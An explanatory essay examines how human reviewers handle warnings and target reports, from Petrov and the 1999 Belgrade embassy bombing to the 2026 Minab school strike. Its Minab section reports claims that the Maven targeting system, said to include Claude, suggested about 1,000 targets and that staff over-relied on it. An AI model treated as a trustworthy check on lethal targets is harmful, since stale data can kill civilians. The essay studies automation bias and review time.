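No Soviet missile warning has been followed by an American nuclear attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right every time. A good reviewer has to handle false alarms correctly and recognise real attacks, and Petrov's success is evidence only about how he handled a false alarm.

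Petrov's reasoning could also have failed. An enemy might fire a few missiles at command centres before the main attack, or launch five by accident. He later said he had thought the odds were about even. An officer who is that unsure should normally pass on the warning with his doubts, but Petrov feared that leaders with very little time would see only the warning.

He also thought that colleagues with a more conventional military background might have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night. The case supports giving reviewers independent knowledge and the authority to disagree, but one success is weak evidence that human review works in general.

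### The wrong building in Belgrade, 1999

Commanders also rely on reports to locate targets. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates the crew had received, but the CIA had meant to provide those of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

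George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. His officers knew the target agency's street address but not its exact position. They estimated the position from building numbers on a nearby street, using a method meant for finding one's way on the ground. That method gives only an approximate position, and it led them to the embassy.

Military staff then checked the target against several databases, including lists of places not to bomb. The embassy had moved across the city in 1996, and none of these databases had its new location. Other reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry made from the same estimate. The entry matched because it was a copy, which is also why governments seemed to confirm Curveball's story about Iraqi laboratories.

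Checking more databases would not have helped if they all had the old address. American diplomats who had visited the new embassy could have identified it, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

China rejected the American explanation. In October 1999, British and Danish newspapers alleged that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately, which the American and British governments denied.

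### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab (Associated Press, 2026). Counts of the dead differ, but *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

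Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that in mid-October the Pentagon had still not published its findings and planned to withhold them until after the November elections. Explanations of the strike therefore come from journalists and anonymous officials.

Strong public evidence shows that the building had long looked like a school. It had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. It also had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had a website.

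Officials told The New York Times that Defense Intelligence Agency data still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reports, says the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

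If these accounts are right, the label was out of date, and the United States already had the information to correct it, but the people choosing targets in Minab did not look where it was recorded. In Belgrade, by contrast, none of the databases the staff consulted had the right address.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Decoder reports that the program included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to CCTV's summary, Pentagon investigators found that some staff had relied too much on AI because they expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who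 blamed people.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since AI did not invent the false label in any of them. Staff may have made the error worse by relying on the AI system for a check it did not perform, which would be a human mistake.

In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not yet ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. Trump had suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawks, the type of missile seen in a video of the attack, but Reuters found that no US official had offered evidence for this.

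### Correct data, wrong conclusion: USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew noticed an aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. They decided it was an F-14 fighter about to attack and shot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died.

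The Navy's investigation compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recorded data. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed, but the recordings showed that it had climbed steadily since take-off and was transmitting a civilian identity code.

One crew member had also reported a military code associated with F-14s. Investigators thought he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. If so, the code was real, but he had matched it to the wrong aircraft. Another crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match.

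The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led some of the crew to unknowingly distort the data. After the first report of an F-14, these crew members interpreted later information to fit that report.

The officers of USS Sides, a smaller American warship nearby, followed the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat. They could have corrected the mistake, but the captain of the Vincennes heard several of his own crew agree and had no reason to know that they were all relying on one early misidentification.

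### Patriot, 2003, and USS Gettysburg, 2024

The captain of the Vincennes had to decide for himself what the aircraft was. Patriot, an American air-defence system, classifies objects automatically and can fire without an operator's command, because an incoming missile may leave its operators only seconds to respond. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen on board.

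The battery that shot down the Tornado had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not respond to the signal used to check whether an aircraft is friendly. The battery also lacked communication equipment that would have given its crew a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the information they had supported the computer's classification.

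The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that operators had learned to trust the software, and it recommended more human control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, almost half the number of real missiles engaged.

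Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting for a person to approve each shot could be fatal. In Iraq, most of the aircraft around it were friendly. Its operators could have reduced the danger to them by requiring confirmation before firing at a single object and allowing automatic fire only during a large attack. This would have slowed the response to a single real missile.

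More time and better information do not always prevent the mistake. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another with a missile. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. In a report published in December 2025, Navy investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost his grasp of the situation, and his team did not help him regain it. The investigators also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group. These are official findings, unlike most of what is known about Minab.

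### An experiment in nine countries

In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested what makes people rely on AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers also varied what they told participants about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

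People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Participants' confidence in their own judgment and the difficulty of the task also affected how much they relied on it. A short course on AI could therefore do harm if it teaches soldiers what the software can do but not how it fails.

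The participants were members of the public who faced no danger and whose mistakes killed nobody. Soldiers have more training but must also contend with commanders, fatigue and deadlines. The study is better evidence that knowledge changes how much people rely on the information they are given than of how often an officer would accept a wrong target.

### How long a person should examine a target

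In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 alleged that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though a sample had shown that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

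The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said that its systems were tools for analysts, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal requirements. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without records of what reviewers opened and how long they looked at it, because analysts may not have followed the rule and the anonymous accounts do not establish how typical a 20-second review was.

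If the officers' description is accurate, their check could catch only a few errors. Suppose the software identifies a militant by his telephone, and he gives the telephone to his brother. The reviewer would still hear a man's voice, and would need to know who has the telephone now to notice the change.

American officials have also defended AI as an aid to human decisions. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time for that judgment or for an analyst's review of a target that software only suggests.

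The number of reviewers matters as much as the speed of the software. If 1,000 suggestions arrive in a day, ten people reviewing at any moment can give each one about 14 minutes, while a single reviewer can give each less than a minute and a half. The public does not know how many people reviewed Maven's suggestions, or how many of the first day's targets had been prepared before the war.

People may still recognise objects better than the software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent and human analysts' at 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old for an AI system, and they don't measure the skill needed in Minab, which was working out what the building was used for.

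Analysts can compare satellite images from different years to look for such changes, but Semafor's military experts did not know whether anyone had requested this for the school. A reviewer who spent 14 minutes rereading the target file would have found the same military label, but she would probably have seen the new wall and the sports field if she had used that time to compare a 2013 image with a recent one.
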